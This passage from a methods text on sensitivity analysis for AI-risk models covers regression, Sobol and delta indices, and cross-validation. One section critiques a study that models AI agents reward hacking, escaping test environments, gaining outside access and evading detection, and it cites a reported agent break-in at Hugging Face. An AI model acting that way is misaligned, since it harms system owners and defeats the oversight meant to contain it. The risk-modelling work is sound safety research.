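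In the chain, the partial correlations are 0.71, 0.58 and 0.45. They rank the inputs in the same order as the standardised coefficients (0.60, 0.43 and 0.30) but are closer together, because a partial correlation measures how closely an input is related to the output after controlling for the other inputs, not how much of the output's spread the input causes. In a risk model that added its inputs, every partial correlation would be 1, even for an input that hardly varied. The standardised coefficient is therefore a better guide to which input is most worth studying.

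Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025), in *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, repeat a common rule of thumb that a regression's R² should be at least 0.7 before its coefficients are used to rank inputs. They compared ranking methods on three environmental simulators and got an R² of 0.89 for one river-flow output, which they call "somewhat exceptional". Where R² fell below 0.7, they added squares and pairwise products of the inputs to the regression, often with little gain. The extra terms also make the ranking harder to interpret, because each input then has several coefficients with no obvious way to combine them.

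The three-step chain has an R² of 0.64, so it fails the rule, but the coefficients still rank its inputs correctly. P increases with every input, and the input with the largest percentage spread has the largest effect by any measure. A low R² is a reason to look for what the linear fit leaves out, but R² alone does not show whether the ranking is right.

### Strong inputs that score zero

Suppose a risk model has a single input x, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the probability of catastrophe is 0.4(x − 0.5)². The probability is 10 percent at either end of the range and zero in the middle. Although x fully determines the probability, the Pearson and Spearman correlations between them are both 0, because the decrease below 0.5 cancels the increase above it. If experts had ruled out values below 0.5, the same formula would have given a Pearson correlation of 0.97.

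The Ishigami function, a standard test case with three inputs, shows the same failure for one of them. Its output rises and falls twice over the range of the second input. In *Computing Global Sensitivity Measures from Given Samples*, Plischke found that a linear regression gives the second input a share of 0.00 and the first a share of 0.19. Yet learning the second input's value would remove 44 percent of the variance on average, compared with 31 percent for the first. Plischke notes that Karl Pearson himself warned in 1912 that, for some relations, assuming a straight line can teach nothing.

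*A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (Iooss and Lemaître, 2014) gives a more practical example, the annual cost of a dyke that protects a factory from a river. In its equations, maintenance gets cheaper as the dyke gets higher, while construction costs start to rise above 8 metres. In a typical year, the total cost therefore falls until the dyke reaches 8 metres and then rises. A regression on 100 runs gave dyke height a share of 0.00. A calculation that used far more runs and didn't assume a straight-line relationship found that height alone accounts for 12.5 percent of the variance, or 18.1 percent including its interactions with other inputs. The regression had an R² of 0.70, so an analyst using the rule of thumb would have accepted it and concluded that dyke height doesn't matter.

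In a plain chain of probabilities, raising the probability of any step can only raise the product, but a simulation over time can produce a U-shaped relationship between an input and the result. In Gan's simulation of an AI laboratory, for example, slowing down both adds and removes hazard, so the total risk could be lowest at some intermediate pace and its correlation with pace could be near zero. The easiest protection is to plot the result against each input before trusting any coefficient, since a U shape is usually easy to see.

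### What a logarithmic scale changes

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln P = ln p1 + ln p2 + ln p3.

A regression of ln P on the logarithms of the three inputs has an R² of 1. The logarithms have variances of 3.24, 1.65 and 0.54, so the inputs account for about 60, 30 and 10 percent of the variance of ln P.

| Input | Standardised coefficient for P | Share of the variance of P | Share of the variance of ln P |
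|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 0.60 | 36% | 60% |
| p2 | 0.43 | 18% | 30% |
| p3 | 0.30 | 9% | 10% |
| Not reproduced by the regression | | 36% | 0% |

The regressions for P and ln P measure different effects, so neither is simply better. The regression for P shows which inputs move the probability of catastrophe by the most percentage points, while the one for ln P shows which inputs multiply or divide it by the largest factors. On the logarithmic scale, a fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million counts as much as a fall from 90 percent to 0.09 percent.

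The inputs in the table rank in the same order on both scales, but a small change to p3 can make the two orders differ. Suppose p3 is 0.5 in nine runs out of ten and 1 in 100,000 in the tenth. Its straight-line share of the variance of P is then about 5 percent, the smallest of the three, because the risk is unaffected in most runs and drops to almost nothing in the rest. Its share of the variance of ln P is 68 percent, the largest. If the low value were 1 in 1,000, the logarithmic share would fall to 42 percent, while the share on the ordinary scale would hardly change. The logarithmic ranking, like the geometric mean of odds, therefore depends heavily on how small a very small probability is. It also can't handle zeros, and if an analyst replaces them with 1 percent, as Froolow did with the survey answers, that choice directly affects the ranking.

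Percentage points are the right scale for a decision with fixed stakes, but the logarithmic scale is better for explaining why two analysts' estimates differ by a factor of a thousand.

R² depends on the scale. *An Entropy-based Coefficient of Determination with Adjustment of Optimization Bias* (2026) compares a statistical model that distinguishes two groups with one that does not. For the same two models, distinguishing the groups cuts the variance by 50 percent on a logarithmic scale and by 62.8 percent on the original scale. An analyst who tries several scales and reports the highest R² has therefore not shown that the inputs explain more.

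There are compromises between the two scales. Becker (2014), in *Improvement of the Reliability and Robustness of Variance-Based Sensitivity Analysis*, worked on models of underground nuclear waste repositories, whose results have much in common with those of catastrophe models. In one set of 3,000 runs, only 491 released any radiation, and the 25 highest results accounted for half of the variance. Becker wanted neither those few runs nor the harmless ones to dominate the ranking, and so replaced each result y with

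log₂(1 + y/a),

where a is a threshold that separates low results from high ones. If an analyst of AI risk set a at 1 percent, probabilities of 1, 3 and 7 percent would become 1, 2 and 3, and everything below 0.1 percent would be close to 0.

The choice of scale changed Becker's conclusions. In the first repository, the most important input was the volume of brine trapped in the salt. For part of the simulated period, its share of the variance fell below 4 percent on the original scale, hardly more than the shares of inputs that did not matter. On three transformed scales, it stayed between 32 and 44 percent. In a second repository, the leading input on the original scale was the rate at which the sealed chamber closes up. On the transformed scales, it was the initial permeability of the seal, which largely determines when the seal fails.

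Borgonovo, Tarantola and colleagues (2014), in *Transformations and invariance in the sensitivity analysis of computer experiments*, warn that an influence measure calculated on a transformed output can mislead when applied to the original output. They recommend measures that are the same on either scale. Unlike the standardised regression coefficient, the Spearman coefficient has this property, because taking the logarithm of P does not change the order of the runs.

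### Ranking the causes of a containment failure

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, 2026) models the risk of such incidents and ranks the model's inputs by correlation. In the model, an incident requires five stages in sequence: the agent takes a forbidden shortcut to a better score (reward hacking), escapes the test environment, gains usable access to an outside system, keeps that access long enough to act, and avoids detection.

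The risk model has seven inputs on a scale from 0 to 1. They are the agent's capability, the pressure to score well, the difficulty of the task, and the weakness of four kinds of control: isolation, credentials, monitoring and authorisation. Each stage has a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is a weighted sum of the inputs that affect it. For the first stage,

z = −3.0 + 1.7 × capability + 1.3 × reward pressure + 1.1 × task difficulty.

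Ozer and colleagues chose the weights and input distributions by judgment and did not fit them to data. They ask readers to use the results only to compare one set of controls with another.

The study simulated 100,000 runs for each of four configurations. With all four controls weak, 2.498 percent of runs ended in an incident. Strengthening only isolation reduced the rate to 1.868 percent, strengthening only monitoring reduced it to 1.093 percent, and strengthening all four controls reduced it to 0.301 percent. The study then ranked the inputs in the weak-controls configuration.

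| Input | Correlation with an incident | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.0884 | 0.781% |
| Monitoring weakness | 0.0343 | 0.118% |
| Credential weakness | 0.0216 | 0.047% |
| Reward pressure | 0.0213 | 0.045% |
| Task difficulty | 0.0165 | 0.027% |
| Isolation weakness | 0.0130 | 0.017% |
| Authorisation weakness | 0.0049 | 0.002% |
| Sum | | 1.04% |

The abstract lists weak authorisation among the greatest influences on risk, but the published ranking places it last. Capability ranks first largely because it affects four of the five stages, while each of the other inputs affects one or two.

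These are *point-biserial* correlations, which are Pearson correlations with an output that is either 1 (an incident) or 0 (no incident). If incidents occur in a share q of the runs, the coefficient is

r = (M1 − M0)/s × √(q(1 − q)),

where M1 and M0 are the average values of the input in runs with and without an incident, and s is its standard deviation. Working backward from 0.0884, the average capability was about 0.71 in the runs that ended in an incident and 0.62 in the others. That is more than half a standard deviation, so the effect is not as small as the coefficient suggests. The formula also keeps the coefficient low whenever the event is rare. Even if an input with a bell-shaped distribution completely determined the outcome, so that incidents happened in exactly the 2.5 percent of runs with its highest values, its correlation would be only 0.37.

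Since the inputs are independent, their squared correlations with the output add up to roughly the R² of a linear regression, which is about 1 percent. That is far below the threshold in the 0.7 rule, but most of the unexplained variance comes from chance rather than from nonlinear effects or interactions between inputs. In each run, Ozer and colleagues calculated a probability for every stage and then used a random draw with that probability to decide whether the stage happened. No ranking of inputs can account for the variance these draws add.

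The variance of the outcome is q(1 − q), or 0.0244. Part of it arises because the inputs change the calculated probability of an incident from run to run. The rest comes from the random draws that determine whether an incident occurs in each run. A rough calculation from the published equations puts the inputs' share at about 1.2 percent of the total. A regression on the outcomes therefore could not have had an R² much above 0.012, and the seven correlations account for most of that.

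The analyst can fix this by using each run's probability of an incident as the output instead of the 1 or 0. The simulation already calculates the five probabilities before it tosses any coins, so the analyst only has to multiply them. By the same rough calculation, the regression would then have an R² of about 0.85, and the correlation for capability would be about 0.8 instead of 0.09. The underlying order of the inputs would stay the same, but the coin tosses would no longer obscure it. This matters most for inputs with nearly equal scores, such as credential weakness and reward pressure, whose order in the published table could easily be due to chance.

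Even without the noise, the ranking would not be valid for other configurations. With weak controls and average inputs, an agent that reaches the last stage already escapes detection about 75 percent of the time, so weakening authorisation further can raise that rate only a little. With all four controls strong, the rate is about a third, so authorisation can have a larger effect. The ranking also depends on the assumed spread of each input. If Ozer and colleagues had assumed a range half as wide for capability, the correlation for capability would have been roughly half as large, even with the same equations.

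A second table in the study gives the incident rate for each combination of capability and monitoring weakness, so it shows how the two inputs interact, which a ranked list can't. Where monitoring is weakest, the rate rises from 0.73 percent in the second-lowest band of capability to 6.20 percent in the highest. The bands cannot be quintiles, as the study calls them, because the lowest capability band has no incidents at any level of monitoring, whereas the equations imply well over a hundred in the fifth of runs with the lowest capability. The bands are probably equal in width instead, which would leave some cells nearly empty. The cell for the most capable agents under the best monitoring also has a rate of zero, but it would contain only about two dozen runs.

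### The perturbation test

Ozer and colleagues also tested whether their findings depended on the exact weights. They multiplied each of the 16 coefficients by its own random factor between 0.75 and 1.25, simulated all four configurations again with 10,000 runs each, and repeated this 300 times. Strong controls throughout gave the lowest incident rate in all 300 draws, and weak controls throughout gave the highest. The reduction in incident rate from the weakest to the strongest configuration ranged from 73.9 to 98.3 percent, with a median of 87.3 percent.

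The perfect score is less impressive than it looks. Multiplying a coefficient by a factor between 0.75 and 1.25 cannot change its sign, so a weaker control raises the risk in every draw. The configuration with strong controls throughout has better controls of every kind than the other three, and the weak configuration is no better than the others on any control. Apart from sampling noise, their places at the bottom and top of the list were therefore certain before the test began. The finding that the reduction stayed above 70 percent is more informative, because the size of the reduction was not certain in advance. That finding still depends on the assumed equations, and the test changed the judgments by no more than 25 percent, though they might be wrong by much more.

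The test covers the order of the configurations, not the order of the inputs. Ozer and colleagues report the seven correlations only for the original coefficients, although they could have recalculated them in each of the 300 draws. Capability would probably have stayed first, because its correlation is more than twice that of monitoring weakness, and changes of 25 percent in opposite directions would not close that gap. The correlations for the four inputs from credential weakness to isolation weakness are much closer together, so their order could well have changed between draws.

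## Ranking inputs by variance shares and shifts in the output distribution

Variance-based indices measure how much of the output's variance would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned an input's true value. They do not assume that the input's effect is linear or always in the same direction. The mathematician Ilya Sobol introduced them in 1993, and most analysts call them Sobol indices.

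### Splitting the variance

Suppose an analyst learns the value of one input, X, while the others stay uncertain. The output Y still varies, but its mean and variance now depend on the value that X turned out to have. Averaging over all the possible values of X splits the variance of Y into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)].

Here E[Y | X] is the mean of Y once X is known, and Var(Y | X) is the variance that remains. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021), in *sensobol*, a guide to a software package for these calculations, show how to see the split in a scatter plot. They cut the range of X into narrow bins and average the output in each bin. The variance of those averages is Var(E[Y | X]), and dividing it by the total variance gives the *first-order index*:

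S = Var(E[Y | X])/Var(Y).

The first-order index can detect an input's effect when correlation does not. In the U-shaped example from the discussion of correlation, where the probability is 0.4(x − 0.5)², both correlation coefficients were 0, but the first-order index is 1 because knowing x leaves no variance in the probability.

If the inputs are independent, the variance splits further, into a part for each input alone, a part for each pair, a part for each group of three, and so on. With ten inputs there are 1,023 parts, too many to be useful. Analysts therefore usually add a single further number for each input, the *total index*, which is the share of all the parts that involve it:

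T = E[Var(Y | all inputs except X)]/Var(Y).

The formula works because, if an analyst knew the value of every input except X, any remaining variance must come from X, alone or through its interactions with the other inputs. T is never smaller than S, and the difference between them is due to those interactions.

The first-order index suits factor prioritisation, while the total index suits factor fixing, because an input is harmless to fix only if it has little effect in any combination. The two indices differ widely in an example from Puy and colleagues, a model of an animal population with three uncertain inputs. The growth rate has a first-order index of 0.03, the lowest of the three, but a total index of 0.76. Its effect depends on the size of the starting population, and that interaction accounts for 67 percent of the variance. Fixing the growth rate because of its low first-order index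 would therefore be a serious mistake.

### The three-step chain in closed form

For the chain P = p1 × p2 × p3, the indices need no simulation. The squared coefficients of variation of the inputs are c1 = 1, c2 = 0.5 and c3 = 0.25. For a product of independent inputs, the squared coefficient of variation of the output is

(1 + c1)(1 + c2)(1 + c3) − 1 = 2 × 1.5 × 1.25 − 1 = 2.75.

Multiplying out the brackets gives seven terms, one for each part of the variance.

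| Part | Term | Size | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 alone | c1 | 1 | 36.4% |
| p2 alone | c2 | 0.5 | 18.2% |
| p3 alone | c3 | 0.25 | 9.1% |
| p1 with p2 | c1c2 | 0.5 | 18.2% |
| p1 with p3 | c1c3 | 0.25 | 9.1% |
| p2 with p3 | c2c3 | 0.125 | 4.5% |
| All three together | c1c2c3 | 0.125 | 4.5% |

The first-order indices, 0.36, 0.18 and 0.09, equal the squares of the standardised regression coefficients because the mean of P rises linearly with each input. The last four rows sum to the 36 percent of the variance that the regression could not explain, and half of that comes from the interaction between p1 and p2.

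The total index of p1 is the sum of the four rows that contain it, which is 0.68. The total indices of p2 and p3 are 0.45 and 0.27. The three add up to 1.41 because each interaction counts toward every input involved in it, so the total indices do not divide the variance into separate shares.

The inputs interact in any chain of multiplied probabilities. Raising p1 by 0.1 raises P by 0.1 × p2 × p3, which is a lot if the later steps are likely and almost nothing if one of them is nearly impossible. The share of variance due to interaction depends on the number of steps and how uncertain they are. In a chain of ten independent steps, each with a standard deviation of a tenth of its mean, interaction accounts for only about 4 percent of the variance. If each step is as uncertain as p3, it accounts for 70 percent.

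In that second chain, research on any single step would do little to narrow the estimate. Every step has a total index of 0.22, but learning one of them exactly would remove only 3 percent of the variance of P on average, and learning five of the ten would remove about 25 percent. On a logarithmic scale the steps add, so learning five would remove half of the variance of ln P. An analyst who reports only first-order indices for a long chain may give the impression that none of the inputs matters.

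### The pick-freeze algorithm

Most risk models are too complicated for a closed formula, so the analyst estimates the indices from model runs. The direct method is a double loop, in which the analyst fixes p1 at 1,000 different values, does 1,000 runs at each to find the conditional mean, and repeats this for the other inputs. For three inputs, this takes 3 million runs. The *pick-freeze* method takes far fewer, because it compares pairs of runs in which some inputs keep their values while the rest change.

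1. Draw two independent samples, A and B. Each has N rows, one for each run, and k columns, one for each input.
2. For each input i, make a copy of A and replace its column i with column i of B. Call the copy A_i.
3. Run the risk model on every row of A, B and all the copies.
4. Calculate the variance of the output, Var(Y), from the results for A and B.
5. Estimate the first-order index of input i as the average over rows of f(B) × (f(A_i) − f(A)), divided by Var(Y), where f is the result of a run.
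6. Estimate its total index as half the average of (f(A) − f(A_i))², divided by Var(Y).

Step 5 works because matching rows of B and A_i share only input i, so any tendency for their results to be high or low together must come from that input. The covariance between the results equals Var(E[Y | X]). Subtracting f(A), which shares no input values with B, removes the square of the mean. In step 6, the two runs differ only in input i, so any difference in their results is due to that input.

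Suppose that in the three-step chain one row of A is (0.1, 0.5, 0.6) and the matching row of B is (0.4, 0.2, 0.5), with results of 0.03 and 0.04. The matching row of A_1 is (0.4, 0.5, 0.6), and its result is 0.12, which is 0.09 more than the result for A. This row contributes 0.04 × 0.09 = 0.0036 to the average in step 5 and half of 0.09², or about 0.0041, to the average in step 6. Over many rows, the averages converge to 0.0016 and 0.0030. Dividing them by the variance of P, 0.0044, gives 0.36 and 0.68.

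The procedure takes N(k + 2) runs in total, or 5,000 for three inputs and N = 1,000. The formula in step 6 is due to Jansen, and *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (2020) treats it as current best practice. *Sensitivity analysis from a single input/output sample* (2023) describes designs that need only 2N runs to estimate all the first-order indices, however many inputs there are. With those designs, the number of runs needed for the total indices still grows with the number of inputs.

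A chain of probabilities takes microseconds to evaluate, so the number of runs is hardly a constraint. For a slow simulation, the analyst can fit an *emulator*, a fast statistical approximation of the model, and calculate the indices from it. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) tried this on a ten-input model of metal strength in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*. An emulator fitted to 1,000 runs gave the same indices as a direct method with 2 million runs, while a pick-freeze estimate from nearly 1,000 runs was much less certain.

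Pick-freeze can give misleading indices if the risk model draws random outcomes within a run, as Ozer and colleagues' model of containment failure does. Two runs with nearly identical inputs can then produce different outputs by chance, and step 6 would attribute the difference to the input that changed. By the rough calculation that put the inputs' share of the variance at 1.2 percent, every input in that model would get a total index of nearly 1. The remedy is again to use each run's probability of an incident as the output.

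### Six inputs to an intelligence explosion

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, applies pick-freeze to a question close to AI catastrophe risk. Tadepalli models a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI research fast enough for progress to keep accelerating even with fixed hardware and a fixed human staff. In his model, this requires two ratios to exceed 1:

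efficiency returns = g_ν/g_R

capability returns = k × s × g_h/((1 − σ) × g_R).

| Input | Baseline | Range | First-order index |
|---|---|---|---|
| g_ν, growth in the work AI does per unit of computing | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | 0.45 |
| g_R, growth in research staff | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | 0.11 |
| k, how quickly long tasks become rare in research work | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | 0.02 |
| σ, how easily one research task substitutes for another | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | 0.02 |
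| s, share of g_h due to better software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | 0.01 |
| g_h, growth in the length of task AI can complete | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | 0.00 |

The growth rates are on a logarithmic scale, so 0.92 means efficiency grows by a factor of e^0.92, or about 2.5, each year. At the baseline values, the efficiency returns are 1.07, barely enough for an explosion, and the capability returns are 3.45.

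The output of each run is 1, meaning an explosion, if both ratios exceed 1, and 0 otherwise. The six inputs fully determine this output, whereas incidents in the containment model also depend on chance. An explosion occurred in 49 percent of 200,000 draws. Tadepalli warns that this figure is only the share of draws from distributions he chose to span the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion.

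Efficiency progress ranks first by a wide margin. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85 percent in the fastest fifth. Inputs that affect only the capability returns rank low because those returns were the only ratio to fall short in just 7 percent of draws, compared with 37 percent for the efficiency returns.

Tadepalli also reports that learning all five inputs other than efficiency progress would remove 24 percent of the variance. He gives no total indices, but the remaining 76 percent must involve efficiency progress, so its total index is 0.76. Of this, 0.45 is its effect alone and 0.31 is interaction with the other inputs. The same method doesn't give total indices for the other five. The index of 0.00 for growth in task length therefore shows that learning that input alone would remove almost none of the variance, but not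 that a simpler version of the model could hold it constant.

The ranking also depends on how Tadepalli combined four published estimates of the yearly rate of efficiency progress: 1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09. His central value is their weighted average, and his spread is a weighted average of the uncertainty he assigned to each. This spread leaves out the disagreement between the estimates, and the resulting range of 0.42 to 2.02 excludes the lowest one. Including the disagreement would probably have given efficiency progress an even larger share, so its first place in the ranking looks more reliable than its 45 percent share.

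An explosion in this sense is an acceleration in AI capability, not a catastrophe. A catastrophe-risk model could use the probability of an explosion as an input, alongside the probability of catastrophe with and without one. If the probability of catastrophe were 12 percent with an explosion and 8 percent without, learning whether an explosion will happen would change the estimated risk by at most four percentage points. The input that most affects the probability of an explosion could therefore have little effect on the estimated risk of catastrophe.

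### Shifts in the whole distribution

A first-order index depends only on how the mean of the output moves when the analyst learns an input's value. Suppose an input is equally likely to be low or high. The probability of catastrophe is uniformly distributed between 4 and 6 percent if the input is low, and between 0 and 10 percent if it is high. The mean is 5 percent in both cases, so the first-order index is 0, even though the probability can exceed 6 percent only when the input is high.

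The *delta index*, which Emanuele Borgonovo proposed in 2007, compares whole distributions instead of means. Let f(y) be the density of the output, the curve that describes how likely its different values are, and f(y | x) the density once the input is known to be x. Then

δ = ½ E[∫ |f(y) − f(y | x)| dy],

where the expectation averages over the possible values of x. The integral is the area between the two curves. Half of that area is the largest change that learning x could make to the probability of any statement about the output. The index is 0 if learning the input never changes the distribution, and it cannot exceed 1.

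In the example, δ is 0.4. Before the analyst learns the input, the output has a 60 percent chance of being between 4 and 6 percent. That chance rises to 100 percent if the input is low and falls to 20 percent if it is high, a change of 40 percentage points either way. The analyst could also tell from the total index, about 0.31, that the input matters, so the case for δ is weaker when an analyst reports both Sobol indices.

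Delta is also the same for P and ln P, so the analyst need not choose between the scales. Francom and Nachtsheim add that it remains usable when inputs depend on each other, even though the decomposition behind the Sobol indices then fails. In their metal-strength model, the three leading inputs had first-order indices of about 0.70, 0.10 and 0.05. Their delta values were closer together, and the second and third inputs swapped places. Both rankings are valid, because an input can have a small effect on the mean of the output and a larger one on the shape of its distribution.

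The drawback of delta indices is that they do not sum to a meaningful total. *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) points out that indices of this type have no equivalent to the breakdown of variance into separate effects and interactions. A delta of 0.2 therefore does not mean that an input is responsible for a fifth of the uncertainty.

### Which factor drives uncertainty about cyberattacks

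Murray and colleagues used delta indices to compare the four factors in their nine cyberattack risk models: number of attackers, attempts per attacker, probability of success and damage. The models cover attacks ranging from phishing by amateurs to ransomware attacks on small and large companies to espionage by states.

The team evaluated every risk model at three levels of AI capability. At the lowest level, attackers get no useful help from AI. The middle level represents the best systems of October 2025, which solved 55 percent of the tasks in one hacking benchmark and 12.5 percent in a harder one. The highest level represents a system that can reliably complete every task in both benchmarks. For almost all the risk models, the distribution of expected loss widened as capability rose.

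Murray and colleagues chart 108 delta indices, one for each combination of nine risk models, three levels and four factors. They found that fixing any single factor was not enough to explain the distribution of total risk, and concluded that all four contribute similarly to the uncertainty. The finding does not establish that the contributions are similar. In the three-step chain, no single input explains the result either, yet the first-order index of p1 is four times that of p3.

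Such a comparison also depends on how the modeller groups the inputs. In the ransomware model, the probability of success is a single factor, but it is the product of several steps, each with its own uncertainty. In the three-step chain, p2 and p3 have first-order indices of 0.18 and 0.09, but treated as one factor they would have an index of 0.32, close to the 0.36 for p1. A team deciding what to study next needs a separate index for each step, because it may be able to investigate one step without learning anything about the others.

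Each run in the study also takes all its values from a single expert, real or simulated, and the simulated experts supplied most of the estimates. If one expert gives high numbers throughout, learning that the number of attackers is high makes it more likely that the run came from that expert, which also changes the expected damage. The delta index for attackers then partly reflects which expert supplied the run's values.

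Murray and colleagues separately calculated how much each factor contributed to the increase in risk due to AI, using the logarithm of the ratio between the factor's mean with AI and its mean without. If AI doubled the number of attackers, quadrupled the damage and changed nothing else, attackers would account for a third of the increase and damage for two thirds. No factor was the largest contributor in every risk model, and the number of attempts was never the largest in any. This ranking can differ completely from a ranking by uncertainty. If everyone agreed that AI would increase the number of attackers exactly tenfold, that factor could account for most of the increase in risk but none of the uncertainty about how large the increase is.

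### The ranking depends on the output

Before ranking inputs, the analyst has to decide which feature of the output matters. *Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) warns that Sobol indices are less appropriate when the analyst is interested in the median, a quantile or the tail of the output. Puy and colleagues give a similar warning about highly skewed outputs, and catastrophe models often produce skewed results.

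Suppose catastrophe can happen by two mutually exclusive routes, so their probabilities add. The probability of route A is equally likely to be 0 or 8 percent. The probability of route B has a 98 percent chance of being 0 and a 2 percent chance of being 20 percent. These two uncertain probabilities are independent, and the mean total probability is 4.4 percent.

If the output is the probability of catastrophe, route A accounts for 67 percent of the variance and route B for 33 percent. If a regulator cares only whether that probability exceeds 10 percent, route B's share becomes 100 percent and route A's becomes 0, because the probability exceeds 10 percent exactly when route B is at 20 percent. The ranking reverses even though the risk model and its inputs stay the same.

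An analyst can apply either kind of index to an output of this sort by recording 1 for each run above the limit and 0 for each run below it, much as Tadepalli did for explosions. *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent sensitivity measures for reliability analysis* (2019) does this for the delta index, which then measures the average change, up or down, in the probability of exceeding the limit when the analyst learns the input's value. If runs rarely exceed the limit, most of the recorded values are 0, and the analyst needs many more runs.

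### What an input is worth to a decision

Someone who has to act on a risk estimate needs to know whether learning an input could change the action. The *expected value of perfect information* measures this in the units of the decision, such as dollars. For an input X, it is

E[max E[payoff | X]] − max E[payoff],

where each maximum is over the available actions. The term on the right is the expected payoff of the best action with present knowledge. The term on the left is the expected payoff if the decision-maker learns X first and then chooses. The difference cannot be negative, and it is zero if the same action is best whatever X turns out to be. Replacing X with the full set of inputs gives the value of learning everything.

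Suppose the catastrophe in the two-route example would cost $100 billion, and a safeguard would remove the whole risk. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is 4.4 percent of $100 billion, or $4.4 billion. A decision-maker who wants the lowest expected cost would therefore buy the safeguard at any price below $4.4 billion.

| Price of the safeguard | Best choice with present knowledge | Value of learning route A | Value of learning route B |
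|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | Buy | $0.80 billion | 0 |
| $6 billion | Do not buy | $1.20 billion | $0.36 billion |
| $10 billion | Do not buy | 0 | $0.28 billion |

If the safeguard costs $10 billion, learning route A's probability is worth nothing, even though route A accounts for two thirds of the variance. The expected loss would be $0.4 billion if that probability is 0 and $8.4 billion if it is 8 percent, so the safeguard would not be worth buying in either case. Learning that route B has a probability of 20 percent would raise the expected loss to $24 billion, and buying the safeguard would then save a net $14 billion. There is a 2 percent chance of learning this, so learning route B's probability is worth $0.28 billion.

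At a price of $2 billion, the reverse is true. The decision-maker will buy the safeguard unless route A turns out to be impossible, whatever they learn about route B. The value of information therefore depends on the safeguard's price, which is not an input to the risk model.

Tadepalli infers from the variance shares that better measurement of efficiency progress has the "highest value of information" for assessing whether an explosion is plausible. The claim does not follow from the shares alone, because he specifies no actions or payoffs. It is still plausible for a decision that depends on whether an explosion will happen. The share of explosions rises from 0 percent in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress to 85 percent in the fastest, so good data on efficiency could change the choice both for someone who would act at a 20 percent chance of an explosion and for someone who would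 act only at 80 percent. The data would be much less useful to a government that intends to impose the same safeguards either way.

The value of perfect information is also an upper limit on the net value of a real study, because a real study reduces uncertainty about an input without eliminating it, and takes money and time.

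## Testing for overfitting and unstable rankings

The ranking of inputs might change if it were calculated from a different set of runs. This is most likely when a regression has many terms and few runs, because it can then fit accidental patterns that would not recur in new runs (*overfitting*). Even without overfitting, the order of inputs with similar scores may be due to chance.

### How noise passes for influence

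Suppose an analyst has 50 runs and regresses the result on 20 inputs, none of which affects it. In a sample that small, every input correlates slightly with the result by accident, and the regression adds these accidents together. With m irrelevant inputs and N runs, the expected R² is

m/(N − 1),

which here is 20/49, or 0.41. The regression seems to explain two fifths of the variance, and the input with the largest accidental correlation comes first in the ranking.

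Adding squares and pairwise products makes this worse. Twenty inputs have 20 squares and 190 products, which brings the regression to 230 terms. With 50 runs, the regression can fit every result exactly (R² = 1), even if the results are pure noise. Infinitely many sets of coefficients fit equally well, and they can rank the inputs in different orders.

The *adjusted R²*, which is 1 − (1 − R²)(N − 1)/(N − m − 1), corrects for the number of terms and reduces the 0.41 to 0. But it doesn't correct for terms the analyst tried and then dropped.

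Overfitting is not a concern when a model runs quickly and has few inputs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* has six inputs and 200,000 draws, so a regression on six irrelevant inputs would have an expected R² of 0.00003. Overfitting becomes a concern when the simulation is slow. In *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025) used a hybrid-electric aircraft simulation that takes two to five minutes per run, and 1,000 runs took them two days.

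Overfitting also arises when the data are experts' answers. In Froolow's survey, 42 people answered six questions about the steps to an AI catastrophe and one about the overall risk. If an analyst regressed the overall answer on the other six, the expected R² would be 0.15 even if the answers were unrelated. Adding squares and pairwise products would raise the number of terms to 27 and the expected R² to 0.66. For the 14 respondents who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the six answers alone would give 0.46. A longer Monte Carlo simulation would not fix this, because it would only resample the same people.

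### Predicting runs that were left out

*Cross-validation* tests a regression on runs that it did not use. In the k-fold version, the analyst takes these steps:

1. Shuffle the runs and divide them into k groups of about the same size, known as folds. Five or ten folds are common.
2. Set one fold aside and fit the regression to the rest.
3. Use that regression to predict the results in the fold that was set aside.
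4. Repeat until every fold has had its turn, so that every run has a prediction from a regression that never saw it.

In *leave-one-out* cross-validation, each run is its own fold. Either way, the analyst combines the prediction errors into a *predictive R²*:

1 − Σ(result − left-out prediction)²/Σ(result − mean result)².

A value of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the regression does no better than predicting the mean, and a negative value means it does worse. The ordinary R² of a regression with an intercept can't fall below 0 on the runs used to fit it, so it can't reveal this problem.

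The five runs used earlier to compare the Pearson and Spearman coefficients are a small example. Their input rises from 0.1 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1.

| Input in the run left out | Result | Prediction from the other four runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | −29.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.4% | 15.8% |
| 0.4 | 3% | 34.4% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 3.2% |

A straight line fitted to all five runs has an R² of 0.54, an adjusted R² of 0.38 and a predictive R² of −0.91. The result rises every time the input does, so the input clearly matters. But the line depends on the one result of 60 percent, which a line fitted to the other four runs would not predict. A negative predictive R² is therefore a reason to distrust the regression, but it does not prove that the inputs have no influence. Fitting the logarithm of the result instead gives an R² of 0.90 and a predictive R² of 0.60.

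When the inputs are irrelevant, the two measures differ more with fewer runs. The next table gives their averages for 20 irrelevant inputs under leave-one-out cross-validation, assuming the inputs and results follow bell curves.

| Runs | Average R² | Average predictive R² |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.69 | −3.1 |
| 50 | 0.41 | −0.8 |
| 100 | 0.20 | −0.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | −0.02 |

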